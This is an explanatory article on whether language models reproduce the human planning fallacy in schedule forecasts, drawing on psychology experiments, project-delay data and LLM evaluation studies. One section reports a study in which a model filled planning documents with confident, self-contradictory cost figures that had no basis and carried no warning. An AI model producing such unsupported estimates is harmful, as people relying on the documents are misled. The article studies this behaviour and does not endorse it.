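# Do language models inherit the planning fallacy when they forecast schedules?

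## What is the planning fallacy, and what would count as a model having it?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a project to finish sooner than similar past projects did, even when one knows how long those took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s. Roger Buehler, who has studied it since the 1990s, writes in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that it affects household chores as well as subway construction.

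People now also ask language models about schedules. These models learn to produce text from a very large body of human writing, which includes many plans and announcements by people prone to the planning fallacy, as well as many accounts of projects that ran late. Finding out which of the two has more influence on a model's forecasts requires testing, and a fair test has to start by defining the human error.

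### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give distributional information too little weight. They later used "inside view" for an estimate built from the steps of the particular plan, and "outside view" for one based on how similar projects turned out. The past projects a forecaster picks as similar are called the reference class.

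The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early, partly because a project finishes on time only if many things all go right. A late delivery, a strike or bad weather can each delay a building. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of staying on schedule, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The plan therefore has about a 40 percent chance of at least one delay, even though each step is likely to go well. People who sense this often add a margin, but Kahneman and Tversky thought the margin was usually too small because the original estimate acts as an anchor. A forecaster who takes the outside view asks how long similar projects usually take, and so does not need to work out what might go wrong.

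In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes running into the distinction himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year he asked the members to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on, and the book took another eight years, a close match that Kahneman calls a fluke. Fox had known the other teams' record when he made his own first estimate, but nothing had prompted him to connect the two, and his figure was close to everyone else's.

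### What the experiments found

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested for the planning fallacy in 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for a best guess of when they would submit. The students also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as poorly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

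On average, the students' best guess was 33.9 days, and they took 55.5. Only about 30 percent finished by their best guess, and more than half missed even their worst-case date, which was 48.6 days away on average. The averages cover only the 33 students who finished. The other four had still not submitted when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so the true delay was longer. Students who named later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

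In another of the paper's five studies, students thought aloud while they estimated when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of their thoughts were about plans for the project, 3 percent about possible future problems and 1 percent about past problems. This fits the inside view well, though students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time.

Reminding people of the past did little to correct their forecasts. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a short computer assignment and asked when they would finish it. Students who received no reminder predicted they would finish an average of 1.3 days earlier than they did. Students who first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments were still 1.0 day too early. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to work out what date their usual habits implied and write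 a plausible story in which they finished then. Their individual forecasts were no more accurate, still missing by just under two days on average, but the early and late errors now cancelled out.

### Forecasting other people's projects

All of these students were forecasting their own work. A language model asked about a bridge or a space probe is an observer, and observers may err differently. To test this, Buehler and colleagues showed new students the details of people who had done the computer assignment without a reminder, including the date each had predicted. Those people had predicted 5.5 days and taken 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, 1.7 too many. Observers who saw only the person's thoughts and plans, with no past record, still predicted 8.0. They seem to have treated the plan as a claim to check, and many wrote about obstacles the planners had left out.

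This result may be partly due to the particular task. The people doing the assignment said they usually finished about one day before a deadline, but this time they finished several days before it. An observer who relied on that record would have predicted too late a finish. Buehler and colleagues expected observers to predict too early a finish when a project takes longer than the record suggests.

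Later evidence for a difference between doers and observers is mixed. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, counted five earlier studies, of which two found that people doing a task gave earlier dates than observers did and three found no difference in bias. In their own first experiment, 106 pairs of students sat across a table, one working and one watching, and the role made no difference to the bias. Both students underestimated the time needed to count 250 sheets of paper, which took about seven minutes, and overestimated the time needed to check a page for spelling errors, which took about four.

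These tasks took only a few minutes, and the estimates were of time spent working. *Self-regulation of time*, a paper on how students plan, separates such estimates from predictions of the date on which a task will be complete. A completion date also depends on waiting, interruptions and other commitments, which are a large part of why big projects run late. There is little evidence that observers of a large project are less prone than its planners to predict too early a date, though it seems reasonable to expect this. If they are, a model that predicted dates too late for other people's projects would be making an error that human observers often make, while predictions that were too early would need some further explanation.

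### Sincere optimism and deliberate understatement

The students seem to have believed their own forecasts. In one study Buehler and colleagues told some participants that the researchers would compare their predictions with what happened, and these participants' predictions were as inaccurate as the others'. On average the students felt 74 percent certain that they would finish academic projects by their predicted dates, but they met 37 percent of those dates.

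Promoters of large public projects have to win approval, and Buehler and colleagues note that some may understate time and cost on purpose to get it. The mayor of Montreal promised a stadium with a retractable roof for the 1976 Olympics, and the roof was in place in 1989. Strikes and economic trouble caused some of the delay, and the dates alone don't show how far the mayor believed his promise. A forecast can also be too early when nobody is deluded or dishonest. If a client always picks the fastest of several bids, the winning bid will tend to be too short even when the bidders are right on average. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book on estimating how long work takes, treats selection and deception as causes of underestimates separate from an optimistic temperament.

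A written forecast usually doesn't show whether the forecaster believed the completion date or set it too early for strategic reasons. A language model could therefore repeat a promoter's understatement of how long a project will take without having any bias of its own.

### Signed error and slip ratio

A project's slip ratio is its actual duration divided by its planned duration. A forecast's signed error is the predicted date minus the actual date, so it is negative when the forecast was too early and positive when it was too late.

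Suppose an agency starts building a telescope in January 2020 and plans to finish in 24 months, in January 2022. It finishes in January 2023, after 36 months. The slip ratio is 36 divided by 24, or 1.5, which means the project took 50% longer than planned. Suppose a model, asked at the start, predicted July 2022. Its signed error is −6 months and the agency's is −12 months, so the model's forecast was closer than the agency's but still too early.

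Averaging signed errors over many projects shows whether a forecaster tends to predict dates that are too early or too late. But early and late errors cancel, as they did among the students who had to use their own record, so a forecaster can lose this bias and still make large errors.

### How a language model could inherit the bias, or escape it

A language model forecaster is a language model that takes a question about the future and returns a date, or a probability that something will happen by a stated date. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, then train it further to give useful answers. The text contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff, so training gives a model with a March cutoff no information about an operator's decision in June to postpone a launch. Many systems therefore use search software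 to find recent articles and add them to the model's input along with the question. These articles may report the postponement, but they will usually also give the operator's new target date, which may be too early as well.

A model could inherit the planning fallacy most directly from announced dates. Agencies and companies publish targets and newspapers repeat them, so a model trained on text about a future launch will have seen the official year many times. A model could also imitate the way people reason about plans. If written planning resembles what the Waterloo students said aloud, it mostly describes steps going well, and a model could reproduce that pattern without any motive. The user's question may also make the forecast more optimistic. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a paper on risk taking, traces overly optimistic forecasts to an inside view that bases predictions on plans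 and scenarios, and a user who pastes a project plan into a question supplies that material.

The training text also includes audits, histories and news reports of delays, along with research on the planning fallacy itself. A model is therefore trained on far more material about late projects than Seymour Fox had read, but like him, it may have trouble applying that record to the case at hand. Buehler and colleagues found that people attribute their own missed deadlines to temporary, specific causes. News reports often explain delays in a similar way, citing a faulty valve, a storm or a late supplier, which can make each delay look like an exception.

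A model also has no stake in the project, and how much this helps depends on why people make the error. *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker) offers an economic theory in which people benefit from optimism because expecting less work ahead makes them happier now. The theory predicts that rewards for speed make the bias worse and rewards for accurate prediction reduce it, and the paper cites experiments that support this. A model forecasting when someone else's bridge will be finished doesn't face any of the work, so on this theory it could have the bias only by picking it up from people. Kahneman and Tversky's account requires no such motive. They observed that the error often persists even when people face a penalty for underestimating, and that detailed knowledge of a case can be enough to keep people from seeing that other cases are relevant. On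 that account, having no stake does little to protect a model from the error, particularly if its input is full of project detail.

We can't tell from these arguments which influence is stronger. Few studies have directly tested models on engineering and mission schedules, and much of the available evidence comes from related kinds of forecast.

### The test

A model has the planning fallacy if its predicted dates are too early on average over a set of projects, and stay too early even when it has the record of how similar projects turned out. The set has to include projects that are still unfinished after their predicted dates, because leaving them out makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, as happened with the four missing theses.

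The condition about the record separates the planning fallacy from plain underestimation, a distinction that *Backward planning*, a paper on ways to reduce the bias, also draws. People may forecast too early a date because they don't know the record or because they misremember it. Roy and colleagues describe a body of research which holds that people forecast short times because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. With a model, the tester can rule out both explanations by including the record in the input. How the tester does this may affect the answer, since the Waterloo students ignored a bare reminder but responded to an instruction to apply the record. A model that corrected its dates only when given such an instruction would still have the bias in ordinary use, but there would be a known remedy.

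Three other faults can produce similar dates. A model whose only information is the official date may repeat it, which passes on somebody else's estimate. That becomes the planning fallacy if the model stays at or near the official date even when it has information on how often such dates slip. Staleness is error from using information older than what was available on the day of the forecast, and it should shrink when the tester supplies current news. General overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow. An overconfident model's 90 percent ranges might contain the true date only half the time, with the misses split evenly between early and late. Kahneman and Tversky treated overconfidence as a separate bias and proposed a separate correction for it.

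## How late do engineering, space and technology projects run?

Large engineering projects usually finish late, but the size of the delay varies widely between types of project, such as a road and a new rocket. Judging a model's forecasts therefore requires schedule records for each type, but much of the published work is about cost. According to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and his co-author Dan Gardner found that 91.5 percent of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. This often-quoted figure includes projects that finished on time but over budget, so it doesn't show how many finished late.

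### Infrastructure and IT

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), from the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, gives a full distribution of delays for 200 nuclear projects, measured against the schedule at the decision to build. The median overrun was 40 percent, a slip ratio of 1.4. A fifth of the projects took more than about twice as long as planned, and the worst took 23 times as long. Only about one in ten finished within 2 percent of the plan. The client, a Swiss energy foundation, had already called for larger cost reserves, so it had a stake in the result. But the sample consists almost entirely of completed projects, which probably makes the delays look smaller than they were.

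Road projects do better. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) cites a database of 863 road projects in 34 countries, six in ten of which finished late. The average overrun was 38 percent, with a standard deviation of 85 percent. Since four in ten finished on time or early, a minority of very late projects must account for much of that average.

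There is less schedule data for IT projects. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (2011) covers 1,471 projects and finds that one in six had an average cost overrun of 200 percent and an average schedule overrun of almost 70 percent. Those projects stood out for their cost overruns, so their slip ratio of nearly 1.7 is a poor guide to the typical IT project. Flyvbjerg has also found that IT cost overruns follow a power law, which makes extreme cases far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Delays may be less extreme, since schedule overruns in the nuclear data had a thinner tail than cost overruns.

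Bad luck alone can't explain the nuclear projects' record, because about half would have finished early if planners had chosen dates they were equally likely to beat or miss. The nuclear study makes this argument about costs and attributes overruns to a mixture of sincere optimism and deliberate understatement. A slip ratio includes the effects of both, so it is useful for correcting a date even when nobody knows what the planners believed.

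### NASA's major projects

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, assesses NASA's major projects every year. Its latest assessment, *NASA* (2026), covers 18 projects in development, the phase in which NASA builds and tests hardware. Together they were 14 years behind their original baseline schedules, an average of about nine months each. But 12 had no delay, one launched three months early, and the other five were between seven months and four years late.

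The median delay is therefore zero, but this is misleading because most of these projects are unfinished. Only four had completed development. One was the space probe that launched early. The other three, an experimental aircraft, a radar satellite and the Orion crew capsule, were 2.8 to 3.8 years late. Of the 14 unfinished projects, 12 showed no delay. Two of those 12 had set their first baselines only in April 2026, and GAO notes that new projects rarely report delays in their first year. NASA had cancelled another of the 12 and stopped or paused three more. The lunar lander project also counted as on schedule because its delay still fitted within the baseline, although its key demonstrations were more than a year late.

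Four finished projects are too few for a general estimate. In 2019 GAO put the average launch delay across NASA's portfolio at about 13 months, then the largest since its assessments began in 2009. Older studies that measure delay as a percentage report different averages. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) lists average schedule growth of 22 percent in a study of 40 missions, 56 percent in one of 25 and 36 percent in one of 10.

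A few projects probably account for much of the delay, as they do for cost overruns. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that 30 of 53 projects since 2009 kept development costs less than 15 percent above their baselines, while three accounted for almost half of all cost overruns. Missions with more cost growth also tended to have more schedule growth in the National Research Council's largest sample, which covered 40 missions (R² = 0.64).

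### Dates announced by companies

Companies often announce a date long before they have a detailed plan. New Space Economy (2026), a website about the space industry, compared the dates SpaceX first announced for milestones with the dates it reached them. For seven new kinds of flight hardware, the median slip ratio was 3.09 and the median delay was about 35 months. All seven took at least about twice as long as announced.

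The language model Claude Opus 4.8 researched and assembled the data, and some rows contain errors. The row for the first Dragon cargo flight to the space station has a target of September 2009 and an actual date of May 2012. It lists a delay of 41 months and a slip ratio of 2.4, but those dates are 32 months apart, and the ratio should be about 1.9. The target is also uncertain, because the flight combined two demonstration missions, and AmericaSpace gives a planned date of March 2010 for one of them. For the first crewed Dragon flight, the website lists a delay of 35 months and a ratio of 2.0. GAO tracks a later milestone in the same programme, which was due in April 2017 and reached in November 2020. Its ratio is about 2.4, counted from the website's start date of September 2014. Neither change affects the median, since both values stay below it.

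SpaceX has also missed dates for things it has never done. To account for these, New Space Economy sorts milestones into four groups:

- Achieved milestones have a known slip ratio, and only these go into the main medians.
- Overdue milestones count as at least as late as they already are. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2016 that people would land on Mars in 2024, so by June 2026 the slip ratio was at least 1.3.
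- Abandoned milestones appear in a separate list, because no final ratio exists.
- When SpaceX changes the definition of a goal, the new version counts as a separate milestone.

The website then uses a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, to include overdue Mars targets. In a drug trial, a patient who is still alive when the study ends has survived at least that long, and the method uses that minimum without guessing the rest. Here it raises the median slip ratio only from 3.09 to 3.19. The method assumes that an unfinished milestone is as likely to be completed as others that had already run equally late, which is doubtful for a goal the company has dropped, such as SpaceX's plan to send a Dragon capsule to Mars in 2018. In February 2017, according to mceglowski in *Musk on Mars*, SpaceX postponed that mission to 2020. It cancelled the mission later in 2017.

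New Space Economy also says that SpaceX eventually achieved all eight of its committed hardware milestones but none of five Mars targets. The list of eight includes only hardware milestones that SpaceX had achieved, so it cannot show how often SpaceX delivers. A broader count by the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) found that SpaceX had eventually delivered 66 percent of 51 commitments, 17 percent of them on time, with an average slip of 2.2 years.

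*NYT Analysis*, by Grind, Ewing and colleagues, compared hundreds of Musk's public goals across his companies with what happened. The Daily Beast reports that the analysis covered more than 600 goals and that fewer than one in five were delivered as promised. Some goals had not yet reached their target dates, which may explain part of the low share.

Other rocket builders are late too. For five programmes, including Boeing's Starliner capsule and Europe's Ariane 6 rocket, New Space Economy found a median slip ratio of 2.26 and a median delay of about 60 months. SpaceX appears to have larger ratios but shorter delays, because it announces much earlier dates. The comparison is rough because the website counts Starliner's delay from January 2017 and the crewed Dragon's from the middle of that year, although both had a target of 2017.

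Slip ratios are less informative for software because a company may announce a release only weeks ahead. xAI, Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 about two months late, which gives a ratio of 2.2. Grok 5 was due by the end of 2025 and was still unreleased on June 1, 2026.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg developed it from Kahneman and Tversky's work, and the UK government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) recounts. For a schedule, it works like this:

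1. Choose a class of past projects similar to the new one. The class should include failures as well as successes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls finding good projects with valid data the hardest and slowest part.
2. Work out each project's slip ratio and sort the ratios from smallest to largest.
3. Decide how sure of the date you need to be. The median ratio gives a date with an even chance of being met, and the 80th percentile gives one with an 80 percent chance. Governments often accept the median across a large portfolio, where early and late projects offset each other, but want about 80 percent for a single important project.
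4. Multiply the planned duration by the chosen ratio. Adjust the result further only on hard evidence that the project differs from the class, since planners tend to think their own project is safer than the others.

Suppose a company decides at the start of January 2027 to build a nuclear waste store, and plans to finish in 60 months, in January 2032. The nuclear distribution gives these dates:

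| Share of past projects that did this well or better | Slip ratio | Duration | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 72 months | January 2033 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 84 months | January 2034 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 122 months | March 2037 |
| 95% | 2.63 | 158 months | February 2040 |

The median forecast is two years later than the plan, and a date with an 80 percent chance of being met is more than five years later. The middle 80 percent of past projects would put the finish anywhere between February 2032 and April 2039. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes how the method moves the promoters' best guess towards the class average and replaces their narrow range with the wider range of the class.

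Forecasters can also use the same table to update a forecast after work has begun. If the store is still unfinished in January 2034, after seven years of work on a project planned to take five, it has run later than half the projects in the class. The median for the remaining half is the 75th percentile of the whole class, a ratio of 1.89, so the new median date is June 2036, more than two years later.

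There is less evidence on how well such forecasts perform on new projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested their Hong Kong cost figures by removing each of 18 road projects in turn and checking it against the rest. The median allowance was enough for nine of them, the expected half, but this method gives a result close to half almost automatically. New Space Economy ran a harder test, using six SpaceX milestones announced before 2020 to predict two announced later. Multiplying by the earlier median ratio gave a date 13 months too late for Starship's first flight and 12 months too early for the first catch of its booster. Two cases can't settle much, but they show that individual forecasts can be off by about a year even when the errors average out.

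### How the choice of class changes the answer

A different reference class would change the forecast for the 60-month plan. Using the earliest estimates for Hong Kong roads, the median finish is April 2033 and the 80th-percentile date is October 2035. The median moves to April 2038 using the five rocket and capsule programmes outside SpaceX, and to June 2042 using SpaceX's new hardware.

The choice of comparison projects matters even within the nuclear class. Of its 200 projects, 177 were power stations and 23 were waste stores. The researchers combined them because statistical tests found no significant difference in their delays. With only 14 high-level and 9 lower-level waste stores, such tests could easily miss a real difference, although the median delays were nearly identical at 40 or 41 percent. A class of only waste stores would have resembled the new project more closely, but 23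 projects provide very little information about the worst 5 percent of delays.

The length of the plan matters as well. New Space Economy fitted this formula to eight SpaceX hardware milestones, with both times in years:

actual time = 1.96 × announced time + 1.13

Under the formula, a project promised in one year takes about 3.1 years, a slip ratio of 3.1, while one promised in five years takes 10.9 years, a ratio of 2.2. A ratio taken from short promises would therefore be too large for long ones. However, the formula is based on only eight points, none with an announced time much longer than three years.

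Old records can also mislead if planning has improved. From 2006, NASA required projects to budget according to probabilistic estimates of cost and schedule. Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018) found in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth* that the policy had the intended effect. A reference class of mostly earlier missions could give dates that are too late for newer ones.

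### Which planned date counts

A project can have several planned dates, and its measured delay depends on which one is used as the baseline. Hong Kong road projects pass through three approval stages, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculated how much extra time projects needed beyond the estimate at each stage. At the first stage, the median was 26 percent and the 80th percentile was 75 percent. At the last stage, just before construction, the median was 8 percent and the 80th percentile was 26 percent. Nine in ten projects still finished later than the final estimate, though usually not by much.

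NASA sometimes sets a new official baseline after a large overrun. GAO's 2026 assessment lists four projects to which this had happened:

| Project | Original date | Revised date | Actual or current date | Months late, original | Months late, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator (aircraft) | Jan 2022 | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 | 45 | 12 |
| NISAR (radar satellite) | Sep 2022 | Oct 2024 | Jul 2025 | 34 | 9 |
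| Orion (crew capsule) | Apr 2023 | May 2024 | Apr 2026 | 36 | 23 |
| Solar Electric Propulsion (thrusters) | Dec 2024 | Oct 2028 | Jan 2029, under review | 49 | 3 |

FOX 35 Orlando's *NASA's major projects busting budgets, schedules* gives the James Webb Space Telescope's first target launch date as 2007. In 2009, NASA set a formal baseline for a launch in 2014, and the telescope launched in December 2021, according to NASA OIG (2024), the agency's inspector general. It was about seven years late against the baseline and about fourteen against the first target. The inspector general attributes overly optimistic schedule assumptions to NASA's "culture of optimism".

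A forecaster has to use slip ratios measured from the same stage of planning as the plan being forecast. Ratios based on first announcements will usually give dates that are too late for a plan that managers have already revised, and ratios based on late revisions will usually give dates that are too early for a first announcement. The ratio also depends on how the milestone is defined. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, was due to launch in mid-2004 and first flew in March 2006, a slip ratio of about 4.5. That flight failed, and the rocket did not reach orbit until 2008. If the milestone had been reaching orbit, the ratio would have been at least 8.

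### Projects that run close to schedule

Small changes to existing hardware tend to be delayed less than new designs. SpaceX reused a booster for the first time about nine months after its target, and launched the third version of Starship about two months late. xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in 122 days by running the power, cooling and networking work in parallel. New Space Economy gives the build a slip ratio of 0.17, but this compares it with an industry norm of 24 months rather than a date xAI had announced. The build still suggests that a project can move quickly when it uses standard parts and needs no test flights or launch licences.

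A deadline set by nature can also keep a project on time. A team that misses a launch opportunity for Mars must wait about 780 days for the next one. The National Research Council found that the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, the Mars Exploration Rovers and a comet mission with a single 25-day window had little or no schedule growth, though all three had significant cost growth. The pressure to meet the window may have raised their costs. Applying a median slip ratio to such a mission could give a launch date on which no launch is possible. A better forecast divides the probability between the planned window and later ones.

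## Do models give estimates that are too short for other people's projects?

Researchers have rarely compared a model's estimate for a human project with the time the project took. In the best available comparison, which covers small software tasks, the model's estimates tended to be too long. That comparison measures hours of work, not completion dates, so it is weak evidence on whether a model would predict too early an opening date for a bridge.

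### A test for the planning fallacy without completion times

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 human biases, including the planning fallacy. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old. For each bias, the researchers wrote a question with gaps, which GPT-4o filled in to suit 200 business scenarios, five times each. This produced 1,000 planning fallacy tests for each model.

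Every test had two versions. In the first, the model chose what percentage of time to allot to a project, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The second version also stated by what percentage similar projects had overrun. Malberg and colleagues counted too small a change between the two answers as a sign of the planning fallacy. They scored all 30 biases with one formula:

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

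Here a₁ is the answer without the record of similar projects and a₂ is the answer with it. The researchers can subtract a reference value, y₁ or y₂, from each answer, and they set k to 1 or −1 depending on which direction counts as biased. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model showed the human bias.

The average score for the planning fallacy was −0.02, while a program that picked answers at random scored −0.05. Only six of the 20 models had positive scores. The highest scores, 0.20 and 0.19, came from two very small Llama models. The smaller of these failed to choose any option in a third of the study's tests. Other biases were much stronger. For example, anchoring, the tendency to answer closer to a number mentioned in the question, averaged 0.39.

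A score near zero is hard to interpret here, even though these results seem to show that the models did not have the planning fallacy. In the formula's most common form, both reference values are zero. Suppose a model allots 40 percent, is told that similar projects overran by half, and allots 40 percent again. Its score is 0, even though it made no adjustment for the overruns. If it raises its answer to 60 percent, its score with k = 1 is (40 − 60)/60, or −0.33. Different reference values would change what a score of 0 means, and the written description of the planning-fallacy test doesn't include them.

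The answer scale is also a problem. It stops at 100 percent, so a model that starts at 80 percent can't raise its answer by half. The overrun is also given as a percentage, so it may act as an anchor. A model told of a 20 percent overrun could lower its answer simply because 20 is a low number.

The main limitation is that the test uses no real projects. Malberg and colleagues write that using true completion times was not feasible, so we can't tell whether 40 or 60 percent was the better answer. A model whose first answer already allowed for delays would have good reason not to change it, but the test could count this as bias. The test covers only one part of the planning fallacy, the failure to use the record, and doesn't measure whether the first estimate was too short.

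The role a question gives a model may also affect the result. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what one has already put in. The model first chose which of two company divisions to fund, and later divided another $20 million between them. When its first choice had done badly, it gave that division $4.65 million on average, compared with $14.41 million when the division had done well. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never backed an executive's plan to reinvest in a division that was doing badly.

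The researchers then told the model to play a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years and whose savings and reputation depended on it. In that role, the model gave the failing division 69 percent of the money on average. This may reflect faithful role-playing more than poor judgment, since the instructions described a person with strong reasons to keep funding the division. The experiments concern money, not time, but they give a reason to test schedule estimates in more than one role. A model told to play a bridge's project manager might estimate the schedule differently than it would if an outsider asked about the same bridge.

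### Engineering figures with nothing behind them

Project documents need many numbers, and a model will supply them even when it has no basis for an estimate. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a version of Claude to write parts of the planning documents for Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned military vehicle. Experts had already written a full set of these documents for a US defence training course. The researchers used 52 requests, each in three versions of increasing detail, and measured how closely the models' text resembled the experts'.

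With the most detailed requests, Claude's text scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 means that the two sets of text are statistically identical. When the researchers read that text closely, they found three recurring faults, one of which they call "unsubstantiated estimates". Their two main examples are both costs:

| Figure | Experts' limit | Model's limit | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one vehicle | $0.6 million | $383 million | about 640 times too high |
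| Total cost of owning the fleet | $3,500 million | $25 million | 140 times too low |

The model's figures also contradict each other, since they put the cost of a whole fleet at less than a tenth of the price of one vehicle. Part of the gap in the second row arises because the experts' figure covers 15 years and the model's covers about five. The model still gave both figures in the correct format, with a short rationale and no warning.

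Neither figure is a schedule, and because the vehicle never existed, the figures can only be compared with other people's estimates. The study also covers a single case, and Topcu and colleagues point out that newer models had already replaced the ones they tested. But the errors do help to distinguish optimism from guessing without information. A consistently optimistic model should underestimate costs. This one greatly overestimated the cost of the vehicle and greatly underestimated the cost of the fleet, which is more like guessing. A completion date in a document of this kind could have just as little basis, and good prose would not help a reader notice.

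### Software tasks with recorded times

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, compared Claude's estimates of how long people's work takes with recorded times, to find out how far they could trust the estimates. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They took 1,000 tasks from JIRA, a program that software teams use to track their work. For each task they had the developers' own estimate and the time the developers then logged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the task's title and description, whereas the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

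The table shows how closely each set of estimates followed the recorded times. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Estimates from | Correlation of rank order | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, given ten past tasks with their true times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude was nearly as good as the developers at ranking tasks by length, but clearly worse at judging how much longer one task was than another. The developers' estimates account for about 45 percent of the variation and Claude's for about 21 percent (the squares of the values in the last column).

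Correlations don't show whether estimates are too short. If Claude had halved every estimate, all its figures in the table would be the same. Tamkin and McCrory report that Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and that its estimates tended to be too long overall, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. Human observers in Buehler and colleagues' experiment made a similar error, predicting that other people would finish their assignments later than they did.

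Any forecaster with little information will overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, so the underestimates for long tasks don't by themselves show a planning fallacy that appears only in big projects. Suppose three tasks take 1, 4 and 16 hours, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart guesses 4 hours for each. The guess is four times too long for the shortest task and four times too short for the longest, although the forecaster isn't biased in either direction. The pattern appears because the tester sorted the tasks by how long they turned out to take, which nobody knew beforehand. A fairer test would sort them by planned length and check whether the model's estimates for the tasks planned to be long were too short on average.

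Past data made little difference. Given ten examples, Claude ranked tasks slightly less accurately but judged their relative lengths slightly better. Ten tasks are a small reference class, and they may have differed considerably from the task being estimated. The examples also gave true times without the original estimates, so Claude could not learn from them how far developers' estimates usually fall short. A stronger test would supply the same team's ratios of actual to estimated time and report the average signed error with and without them.

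These were also small pieces of work, and the logged hours leave out time spent waiting, for example for somebody's approval.

### Studies that compare models with human estimates

Several other studies compare a model's estimates with people's, including METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had a model read records of its staff's work with coding agents and estimate how long the same work would take a person without AI. It compared the results with 34 estimates by staff members, most of them about their own work. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

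METR notes that this score is higher than either the developers or Claude achieved on the JIRA tasks. But the JIRA scores measure agreement with recorded times, while METR's measures agreement with staff estimates. If the staff had guessed half the true time for every task, a model that did the same would have scored a perfect 1.

Research on story points has the same limit. Software teams use story points to rate how much effort a task needs compared with their other tasks, and a point has no fixed length in hours. Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, built a system in which several models discuss a task with human developers until they all agree on a rating. The developers who tried it were very positive about the experience, but that is not evidence that the ratings were accurate. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models*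 (2026) argues for giving a model a few rated tasks from the same project so that it can learn the team's scale. These examples are data on past work, but the data are past estimates, so if the team habitually rates difficult tasks too low, the model will learn to do the same.

None of these studies covers construction or checks a predicted completion date against the actual one, so their results can't be compared with the slip ratios for roads, nuclear plants or spacecraft.

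### Do models copy the estimates of human planners?

In *Coding agents sense of time*, the software researcher Monperrus argues that models learned from text about human work how long software takes to build. He describes Claude planning three to four weeks for a feature and then finishing it in eleven minutes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found a milder form of this error in experiments, where models predicted minutes for tasks that took them seconds. These errors concern the models' own work rather than other people's projects, but they suggest that models give durations on a human scale.

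Human durations, however, include both how long people expected work to take and how long it actually took. Monperrus lists both among the sources of training text. Teams' forecasts for their next few weeks of work give expected durations, and a blog post mentioning that a job took two weeks gives an actual one. A model would inherit planners' tendency to underestimate only if it mostly reproduced forecasts.

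Researchers could find out which of these a model does by using tasks with both an estimate and a recorded time, as the JIRA tasks have. Suppose that developers estimated an average of 10 hours for a set of tasks, and that the tasks took an average of 14. The possible explanations predict different results:

| If the model... | Average estimate | After more detail about each task | After learning that such tasks take 40% longer than planned |
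|---|---|---|---|
| copies planners' estimates | about 10 hours | still about 10 | rises to about 14 |
| has learned typical durations but lacks information about the task | about 14 hours, with large errors both ways | about 14, with smaller errors | little change |
| has the planning fallacy | well below 14 hours | still well below 14 | still well below 14 |

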